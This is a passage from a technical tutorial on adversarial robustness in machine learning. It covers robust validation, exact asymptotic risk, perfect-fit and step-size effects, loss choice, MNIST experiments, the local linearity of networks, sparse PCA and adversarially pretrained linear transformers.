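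4. **Choose by robust validation error.** This is the share of held-out examples whose signed score is below ε‖w‖₁. Natural validation error is a poor substitute. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network adversarially, its natural validation error had gone flat while its adversarial validation error had not, so they used the latter to decide when to stop.

5. **Compare signal and loss by group.** The table of signal and loss from earlier works here too, as long as the signal comes from held-out examples. A group with a large loss and almost no held-out signal consists mainly of fitted noise.

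A final test set, which plays no part in these choices, then gives an honest estimate of both risks.

### Exact predictions when features and examples both grow

The bounds above describe how risk scales but do not determine the constants. Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2022) calculate the limiting risks exactly in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Linear Classification*. They let the number of examples n and the number of features d grow together with n/d fixed. The features are independent with variance 1, the means satisfy ‖μ‖₂ = 1, and the budget is ε₀/√d, which keeps the attack's effect comparable to the signal.

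In this limit, three numbers describe a trained classifier well enough to give its robust risk. A is the component of w along μ, B is the length of the rest of w, and C is ‖w‖₁/√d. The robust risk formula becomes

robust risk → Φ( −(A − ε₀C)/√(A² + B²) ).

Predicting A, B and C from the training procedure is the hard part. Taheri and colleagues show that A, B and C solve an optimisation problem with eight scalar unknowns, however many features there are. Simulations with 200 features agree closely with the theory.

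In their calculations, the best training budget is typically larger than the test budget, especially when data is scarce, and it falls as n/d grows. The running example with useless features suggests why, since with 100 examples a threshold of 0.4 did far better than the true budget of 0.1.

Adversarial training can also lower natural risk. With very few examples per feature, it makes little difference. With somewhat more, training with a modest perturbation budget improves natural accuracy, presumably because it removes weights that are mostly noise. With plenty of data, there is less noise to remove, and the usual trade-off between natural and robust accuracy returns.

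Taheri and colleagues also describe concurrent work by Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, who derived exact results of this kind for adversarial training and extended them to robust support vector machines. The main difference is that Taheri and colleagues include a ridge penalty, which lets them study data sets with more features than examples.

### Fitting clean data perfectly can still hurt

With enough features, a linear classifier can classify every training example correctly even under attack. Scaling up the weights then always lowers the logistic loss, so the loss has no finite minimizer. Gradient descent keeps increasing the weights, and their direction approaches the robust max-margin direction, which maximizes the smallest signed score after the attack divided by ‖w‖₂.

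Donhauser and colleagues found that a perfect fit does badly even when the labels contain no errors. In their data, the label is the sign of the first feature, and all other features are useless. With 1,000 examples, 8,000 features and a perturbation budget of 0.1, they trained adversarial logistic regression with different ridge penalties. Both natural and robust risk were clearly lower with a substantial penalty than with one close to zero. Stopping gradient descent early had the same effect.

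The perfect fit still did worse when Donhauser and colleagues repeated the training with only label-preserving perturbations, and the robust risks were similar. They ran this test because errors introduced by the original training attack could have explained the result. A shift of 0.1 moves the first feature across zero in about 8% of examples, which makes their labels wrong.

They conjecture that the cause is how the weights spread out. In very high dimensions, the training inputs are nearly orthogonal. To raise the smallest margin, the classifier has to fit each example separately, which spreads weight over many useless features and raises ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. A strong ridge penalty makes the average margin matter more than the smallest one. In their simulations, the ratio of norms rose and fell with the robust risk.

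A short calculation supports this. When the ridge penalty is very strong, all the weights are small and the logistic loss is nearly linear, so the minimizing weights are proportional to the soft-thresholded averages. In this data set, the average for the first feature is about 0.8, and the averages for the useless features have a typical error of 0.03. Soft-thresholding at 0.1 keeps only about a dozen of the 7,999 useless features and gives a natural risk of about 2%, compared with 41% for the averaged weights without thresholding.

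Donhauser and colleagues also flipped some of the training labels. Moderate label noise lowered the robust risk of the classifier without a ridge penalty, because it made a perfect fit impossible. A well-chosen ridge penalty always did better, so they don't recommend adding wrong labels.

### Large steps in gradient descent

Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, prove that gradient descent reaches the robust max-margin direction with any constant step size, as long as some linear classifier gets every attacked training example right. An earlier proof required step sizes exponentially small in √d.

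However, convergence is extremely slow. After t steps, the distance from the limiting direction is of order (ln ln t)/(ln t), and for one data set with two features this rate is exact in the limit. By that formula, the distance is 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion. Given the results of Donhauser and colleagues, this isn't necessarily a drawback, since the weights may be more robust before they converge.

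In ordinary logistic regression, a well-chosen large step size makes the training loss fall roughly as 1/T² after T steps, instead of 1/T. Feng and Paudice show that adversarial training has no such guarantee. For any budget below 2 and any sufficiently large T, they construct a data set on which the loss after T steps is still above a fixed constant, whatever the step size.

The construction has a single example with one strong feature of value 2 and a huge number of weak features whose values are below the budget. The best weight for each weak feature is zero, but gradient descent keeps overshooting it. One update moves a slightly positive weight below zero, and the next moves it back above. Each of these weights is tiny, but their combined contribution to ‖w‖₁ outweighs the progress on the strong feature.

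This worst case is extreme, since at a budget of 0.3 the construction needs over 30 billion weak features. On any fixed data set that is separable under attack, the loss still falls at a rate close to 1/t. The oscillation comes from the kink in the l1 norm at zero, which is a good reason to use a solver that can set weights exactly to zero.

### The choice of loss affects how much noise the weights contain

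Losses with the same ideal weights can differ greatly in how much noise they fit. *Tail Geometry and Statistical Efficiency of Adversarial Ramp Fitting* (Wang, Wang and Chen, 2026) studies l2-bounded attacks on nearly low-rank data, in which a few features carry most of the variation and many others contain only faint noise. It compares averaging with the ramp loss, which is 1 for wrong predictions, falls linearly to 0 as the attacked signed score rises to a chosen width, and stays at 0 beyond it.

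In the main example, one feature has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and 32 useless features have a standard deviation of 0.15. Averaging and the ramp loss would both give the useless features zero weight with unlimited data. With finite data, the ramp loss gives them weights with about 28 times the variance that averaging does, so its weights on these features are typically about five times as large.

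This figure is the product of two effects of similar size. Only 19% of the examples fall on the sloping part of the ramp, and the rest have no influence on small changes to the weights, which raises the variance by a factor of 5.4. The limit on the length of the weight vector adds another factor of 5.2, because shifting some weight from the signal feature to quiet features also removes noise from the score, so the change raises the loss less. In simulations with 8,192 examples, the measured ratio was 26.6.

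The absolute error is small because the useless features have such small amplitudes. The predicted ratio is 70 without an adversary in training and falls to 28 at a budget of 0.25 and 14 at 0.5, so the attack doesn't explain the ratio. The width of the ramp matters much more. Making it five times wider lets more examples influence the fit, and the ramp classifier's excess risk under attack drops from 27 times that of averaging to slightly below it.

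Averaging is also very sensitive to corrupted training examples. When Wang and colleagues shifted the useless features 6 units towards the label in 5% of the training examples, the narrow ramp's excess risk on clean data was about 0.5% of averaging's. Averaging gives every example the same influence, including the corrupted ones, whereas the ramp loss ignores most examples that already look easy.

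## Testing the formulas on real data and nonlinear models

Pixels and most other real measurements don't follow a Gaussian distribution, but only the last step in deriving the robust risk assumed that they do. For any data, the worst attack lowers every signed score by ε‖w‖₁, so we can estimate the robust risk by counting the fraction of examples whose signed score is below ε‖w‖₁.

### Counting scores

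For a linear classifier and a set of labelled test inputs,

empirical robust error = share of test inputs with y(w·x + b) ≤ ε‖w‖₁.

Setting ε to zero gives the natural error. (This version counts ties as errors.)

Suppose a classifier has an l1 norm of 5, and ten test inputs have these signed scores:

−0.8, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4, 1.9, 2.2, 2.7, 3.5, 4.2.

The Gaussian formula requires only the mean and standard deviation of the scores, which are 1.7 and 1.44. The table compares the formula's results with the counts.

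| Budget ε | Threshold ε‖w‖₁ | Scores at or below it | Empirical error | Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 10% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 4 | 40% | 31% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 6 | 60% | 58% |

The two methods agree fairly well here, but one unusual input can make the formula inaccurate. If the highest score were 42 instead of 4.2, the counts would stay the same, but the formula's estimate of natural error would rise from 12% to 33%.

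We can get the error at every budget from one pass through the test set by dividing each signed score by ‖w‖₁ and sorting the results. Steunou and colleagues recommend reporting the share of inputs that stay provably safe at each budget, which lets us compare classifiers without relying on a particular attack.

Ten inputs are far too few in practice. With n independent test inputs and a true robust risk of r, the standard error of the estimated risk is √(r(1 − r)/n). For 2,000 inputs and a risk of 25%, this error is about one percentage point.

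### Limits on pixel values

The count assumes the adversary can move every feature by the full ε. If pixels must stay between 0 and 1, some of these moves are impossible, and the count becomes an upper bound on the robust error.

The earlier classifier, with weights (2, −1, 2) and intercept −1, gives the input (0, 0.3, 1) from class +1 a score of 0.7. At a budget of 0.2 the full loss is 1, so the test counts this input as an error. But to cause the full loss, the adversary would have to lower the first feature below 0. The best permitted attack changes the input to (0, 0.5, 0.8), which has a score of 0.1, so the classifier still predicts +1.

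We get the exact error by replacing ε|w_j| with |w_j| times the smaller of ε and the distance feature j can move in the harmful direction before leaving its valid range. The resulting loss of margin depends on the input, so we have to calculate it for each one. The correction can be large for handwritten digits because most pixels are blank, and an adversary gains nothing from a blank pixel if the attack requires reducing its ink below zero.

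### Two experiments on handwritten digits

Two older experiments tested linear classifiers on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the test by Goodfellow and colleagues on 3s and 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at a budget of 0.25. By the counting rule, about 97% of the images had a signed score between 0 and 0.25‖w‖₁.

If the scores were Gaussian, these two error rates would correspond to a natural margin of 2.14 and a margin under attack of −2.33. The margin would then reach zero at a budget of about 0.12, where half of the images would be misclassified. This is only an interpolation, but it suggests that the budget of 0.25 was about twice what the attack needed to reach a 50% error rate.

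Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell 5s from 7s, with and without adversarial training, and attacked them with a budget of 0.2.

| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| l1 norm of the weights | 41.08 | 13.69 |
| Natural accuracy, training images | 98.38% | 94.05% |
| Natural accuracy, test images | 92.10% | 70.05% (as printed) |
| Accuracy under attack, training images | 13.69% | 76.05% |
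| Accuracy under attack, test images | 14.95% | 74.65% |

Adversarial training cut the l1 norm by two-thirds and raised test accuracy under attack from 14.95% to 74.65%. The smaller norm alone doesn't show that the classifier became more robust, because rescaling a classifier changes its norm but not its predictions. Robustness depends on how far the attack lowers the scores relative to their spread. If we convert the training accuracies into Gaussian margins, this drop is 3.2 for the standard classifier and 0.85 for the robust one, so adversarial training did more than rescale the classifier.

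One number in the table must be wrong, because it lists a test accuracy of 74.65% under attack and 70.05% without it, and accuracy under attack can't exceed natural accuracy on the same images. The value 13.69 also appears as both an l1 norm and an accuracy, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. The table is a poor basis for estimating how much natural accuracy is lost by making a model robust, since the loss is 22 percentage points in the test figures but only 4 in the training figures.

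### Which pixels get weight

Tsipras and colleagues also checked the threshold on individual features. For each pixel, they calculated the average of its value times the label. When the classes are equally common, this is half the difference between the pixel's two class averages, which is μ_j in the Gaussian model. At a budget of 0.2, a pixel counts as robust only if its average value differs by more than 0.4 between 5s and 7s.

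The standard classifier put weight even on pixels with very weak correlations, while the adversarially trained one put none on pixels whose correlations fell below a threshold, as soft-thresholding predicts.

They then tried to get the same benefit without adversarial training. They ranked the pixels by correlation with the label, kept only the top ones, and trained a classifier on them in the ordinary way. Beyond a certain point, adding more pixels raised natural accuracy and lowered robustness. With few pixels, this classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one.

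That last result is a bit surprising because no selection of features can beat soft-thresholding in the Gaussian model with independent features and known means. But MNIST pixels are correlated, and the classifiers were trained on a finite sample. With limited data, the best threshold can be well above the perturbation budget, and selecting pixels strictly has an effect similar to raising the threshold. The adversarially trained classifier may also not have reached its optimum after 100 passes of gradient descent.

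Real features don't divide neatly into strong and weak ones. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2025), in *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*, examined MNIST images of 0s and 1s. After centring, the pixels that separate the digits best had means of about 0.2, some rarely used pixels had means of about 0.01, and the rest of the background was close to zero. They describe the transition between these groups as gradual. On such data, a slightly larger budget removes a few more pixels, without the sudden switch seen at 0.15 in the running example.

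### Networks as locally linear classifiers

A neural network has no single weight vector, but near a given input we can approximate it by a linear function. Let f(x) be the network's lead for the true class over a rival class, and let g be the gradient of f at x. For a small perturbation,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + g·δ.

The gradient g now replaces the weights. The predicted worst perturbation is −ε sign(g), and the predicted loss is ε‖g‖₁. Because g varies from image to image, the predicted worst perturbation is no longer the same for every image in a class.

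Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are linear enough for their linearity to explain their adversarial examples. Designers choose components that behave linearly over wide ranges because such networks are easier to train. One common component is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Goodfellow and colleagues cited the success of the fast gradient sign method as evidence. On CIFAR-10, with pixels rescaled to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, an attack with a budget of 0.1 gave a convolutional network an error rate of 87%, and the network assigned an average probability of 96.6% to incorrect labels. Such high confidence would be expected from a nearly linear network, because a linear score keeps changing at the same rate after the input crosses the decision boundary.

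Still, this is indirect evidence. A curved function can also fall far enough along the attack direction to change the label.

In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the linearity directly. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many small regions, and the gradient changes only at the borders between them. Their algorithm finds every border along a straight line between two inputs. They applied it to the line from an image to its adversarial version, and to a line of the same length in a random direction.

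If the network were linear over the whole attack, the first line would cross no borders. It crossed many, usually more than the random line did. On one of the two image collections, the median ratio of the first line's crossings to the random line's was 1.36 for normally trained networks, with the middle half of cases between 0.99 and 1.76.

Crossing many borders would not matter if the gradient hardly changed at each one, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the path to the adversarial image. The average error was above 250%. They conclude that the linear explanation rests on a false assumption.

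This is strong evidence against treating a network as one linear classifier throughout the attack, but weaker evidence against the attack's logic, which only requires the score to fall along one direction. The gradient can change a lot in other directions without affecting how the score changes along that one.

### How far the linear prediction holds

In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) tested how well a linear prediction matches the response of image encoders, the parts of networks that turn an image into a list of features. They gradually increased a perturbation and recorded when the encoder's response departed from the linear prediction by more than 10%, in either squared length or direction. They measured the perturbation's size as the root-mean-square change per pixel, which is an l2 measure.

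For random directions, the median departure in the seven main encoders came at 0.05 to 0.31 grey levels, where one grey level is 1/255 of the pixel range. In six of the seven, it came at a perturbation smaller than the error from rounding an image to 8 bits, which is about 0.29 grey levels.

They also tested ODIN, a method for detecting unfamiliar images that moves every pixel by the same small amount according to the sign of a gradient. Its step has the same form as the fast gradient sign attack, with a size of 0.357 grey levels. Across four classifiers:

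- The score changed in the predicted direction for at least 97.8% of images.
- The median change was only 31% to 64% as large as predicted.

So the linear account gets the direction of the change right far more reliably than its size.

The predicted size of the response can be too large or too small. Along the encoder's most sensitive direction, the response fell short of the prediction from the start. Along random directions, it first exceeded the prediction, with a median peak of 1.3 to 8 times the predicted squared length, and later fell short. So a lead greater than ε‖g‖₁ doesn't prove that an input is safe for a network, although the corresponding test does prove it for a linear classifier.

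DeepFool, an l2 attack, treats the classifier as linear, steps just past the nearest predicted boundary, and repeats if the label hasn't changed. On a linear classifier, one step would always change the label. In tests by Szymkowiak and colleagues, the first step changed the label for only 8.5% to 39.4% of images, depending on the classifier.

### Does adversarial training make networks more linear?

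Sotoudeh and Thakur found up to five times fewer linear pieces in robustly trained networks than in normally trained ones. In *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) likewise found that adversarially trained networks stayed close to their linear approximation for perturbations up to the size used in training, even in adversarial directions. But Szymkowiak and colleagues found no such improvement in networks trained against l2 attacks of various sizes, where the median departure stayed between 0.20 and 0.23 grey levels.

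The last two results differ at least partly because they use different measures. Roth and colleagues measured the absolute distance between the response and the linear prediction. Szymkowiak and colleagues compared the response with the size of the prediction, and adversarial training reduced the prediction's mean squared length by a factor of about 1,700 over the range of training budgets. If the predicted change is 0.01 and the actual change is 0.02, for example, the absolute error is only 0.01 but the relative error is 100%.

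For robustness, the absolute size of the change in a network's output matters more than whether the change is linear, because a perturbation that barely moves the output is unlikely to change the predicted class. This resembles the linear case, where robust training reduces ε‖w‖₁ relative to the signal.

### Sparse representations

Another way to reduce the adversary's influence is to restrict which pixels each internal feature can use. Steunou and colleagues compared two methods of compressing images before classification. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds weighted sums of pixels, called components, that capture as much of the variation between images as possible. Sparse PCA does the same but sets most weights to zero. In their MNIST experiment, sparse PCA kept about 5% of the weights in each component.

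This might help because a component spread over fewer pixels has a smaller l1 norm, so an adversary can move it less. A component with an l2 norm of 1 has an l1 norm of 28 if it is spread evenly over all 784 pixels, but about 6.2 if it is spread evenly over 39 pixels, or 5% of them. At a budget of 0.1, an adversary can move the first component by 2.8 and the second by 0.62.

The whole classifier could still have dense weights, because two hundred sparse components can together cover every pixel. Sparsity might also reduce the signal. Steunou and colleagues point out that their guarantee improves with sparsity for a given margin, but sparsity alone doesn't ensure that the margin stays large.

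They therefore tested it, using between 100 and 200 components followed by a small nonlinear network with two hidden layers. Accuracy on unaltered images was nearly the same for both methods. Under the fast gradient sign attack with an l-infinity budget, the MNIST results were:

| Budget ε | Ordinary PCA | Sparse PCA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | below 80% | above 95% |
| 0.2 | near chance | about 70% |

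The advantage was larger under attacks that take many small steps. Classifiers of airplanes and frogs showed the same pattern at lower accuracy. Under l2 attacks on MNIST, the two methods performed similarly for small budgets, and sparse PCA did better only for larger ones. This fits the theory, since concentrating a fixed l2 norm on fewer pixels reduces only the l1 norm.

Because the final network is nonlinear, these figures are only upper limits on robust accuracy.

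### Linear transformers

Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can learn a new task from labelled examples in their input, without any change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. Two papers study whether adversarial training on many tasks can make a transformer robust on tasks it was not trained on. In both, the adversary changes only the new input that the transformer has to classify, not the labelled examples.

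Both papers analyse linear transformers, which omit the nonlinear softmax step of the usual attention mechanism. Once the examples are fixed, the model's output is a linear function of the new input, so the formulas for linear classifiers apply exactly to attacks on that input. The model is nonlinear only in how it turns the examples into weights.

Kumano and colleagues use an l-infinity budget. Each of their d training tasks has one strong feature equal to the label, while the others point weakly towards the label with an average size of λ/2. As a warm-up, they consider an ordinary linear classifier that gives every feature a weight of 1. The attack cancels its mean score at a budget of

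ε = (1 + (d − 1)λ/2)/d,

which is the average of the class means, or the break-even budget. With λ = 0.1, it is 0.525 for two features, about 0.098 for 20 and about 0.051 for 1,000. As weak features come to dominate, it approaches their own mean of 0.05.

A linear classifier that uses only the strong feature is robust, but it fails on a task where a different feature is the strong one. Kumano and colleagues prove that an adversarially pretrained linear transformer with a single layer can find the robust features of a new task from its examples. The guarantee fails when non-robust features vastly outnumber robust ones. The transformer also has lower natural accuracy than a normally trained one and needs more examples to reach the same accuracy.

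Kumano extends this to deeper linear transformers and general Gaussian data, but with an l2 budget of ε√d. The tasks share the same mean and covariance, rotated at random. For one task, before rotation, the weights with the lowest robust risk are

w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ,

where I is the identity matrix and τ (tau) grows with the budget. This is the earlier solution Σ⁻¹(μ − z) with z = τw. To see the effect, take two independent features, both with mean 1, and with variances 1 and 0.01. The natural weights are 1 and 100. At an l2 budget of about 1.1, τ is 1 and the weights become 0.5 and 0.99. The quiet feature loses most of its advantage, but unlike with soft-thresholding, its weight never reaches zero.

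Each layer of the transformer can add one more power of the covariance matrix Σ, giving terms such as μ, Σμ and Σ²μ. Kumano proves that, with enough layers, adversarial pretraining on T tasks followed by N examples of a new task gets within order 1/√T + 1/N of the lowest possible robust risk. For independent features, the number of layers needed is the number of different variances among the features that carry signal. If there are at least two such variances, standard pretraining can't reach the lowest robust risk, even with unlimited data. If there is only one, the natural weights are already the best defence against an l2 adversary.

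The trade-off with natural accuracy also persists with unlimited data. It shows up in Kumano's experiments with more realistic six-layer transformers, which do include softmax. Each had to separate two classes of images that were absent from its training:

| | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, standard training | 77.4% | 27.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 67.0% | 52.8% |
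| Caltech-256, standard training | 78.0% | 23.8% |
| Caltech-256, adversarial training | 74.6% | 62.4% |

These models are far smaller than current commercial ones, and Kumano says that the practical value of the approach at that scale remains unknown.

### Flexible classifiers and small budgets

If a classifier can take any shape, how much must it change to become robust? Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, answer this for two classes and any norm on the perturbation. They compare the boundary that minimises natural risk with the one that minimises robust risk. Within any bounded region, the distance between the two is at most

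C√ε if the natural boundary may have corners, or Cε if it is smooth in a sense suited to the norm.

The constant C depends on the data and the number of features but not on ε. The theorem also requires the two classes' probability densities to separate steadily on either side of the natural boundary.

The running example behaves as the theorem predicts. Its best robust classifier is linear, so we can measure the angle between the soft-thresholded weights and the natural ones. The angle is roughly proportional to the budget ε when ε is small, at 1.7° for ε = 0.01 and 3.6° for ε = 0.02. But it reaches 29° at 0.1 and 56° at 0.15, where the weights of the weak features become zero.

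This seems hard to square with Theorem 2.1 of Tsipras and colleagues, by which high natural accuracy can force robust accuracy close to zero. Morris and colleagues describe that trade-off as one among linear classifiers, which would explain the difference. However, Theorem 2.1 covers every classifier, so flexibility can't be the explanation. (It does explain Nakkiran's example, where rounding the features defeats the attack.)

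The two theorems are compatible because they concern different budgets. Theorem 2.1 requires ε to be at least 2η, twice the mean of a weak feature. Morris and colleagues fix the data and let the budget shrink, so ε eventually falls below 2η and Theorem 2.1 no longer applies. With more and weaker features, the budget has to be smaller before this happens, and the constant C can be larger to account for this. At a budget of 2η, the bound Cε may be too large to rule out a drastic change in the boundary. The strong feature in Theorem 2.1 also takes only two values, so that model would need a little added noise to meet the other theorem's conditions on the densities.

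The theorem limits how far the best robust boundary moves from the natural one, but it does not guarantee a low robust risk. If the classes overlap heavily, both boundaries can perform badly under attack.

Learning such a boundary from examples is another problem. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that a large enough network can represent a robust function, but training isn't guaranteed to find it. Morris and colleagues extend their bounds to finite data, using on the order of ε^(−Cd) examples, where d is the number of features and this C is a different constant, between 1.5 and 3. For ten features and a budget of ε = 0.1, that is between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰.
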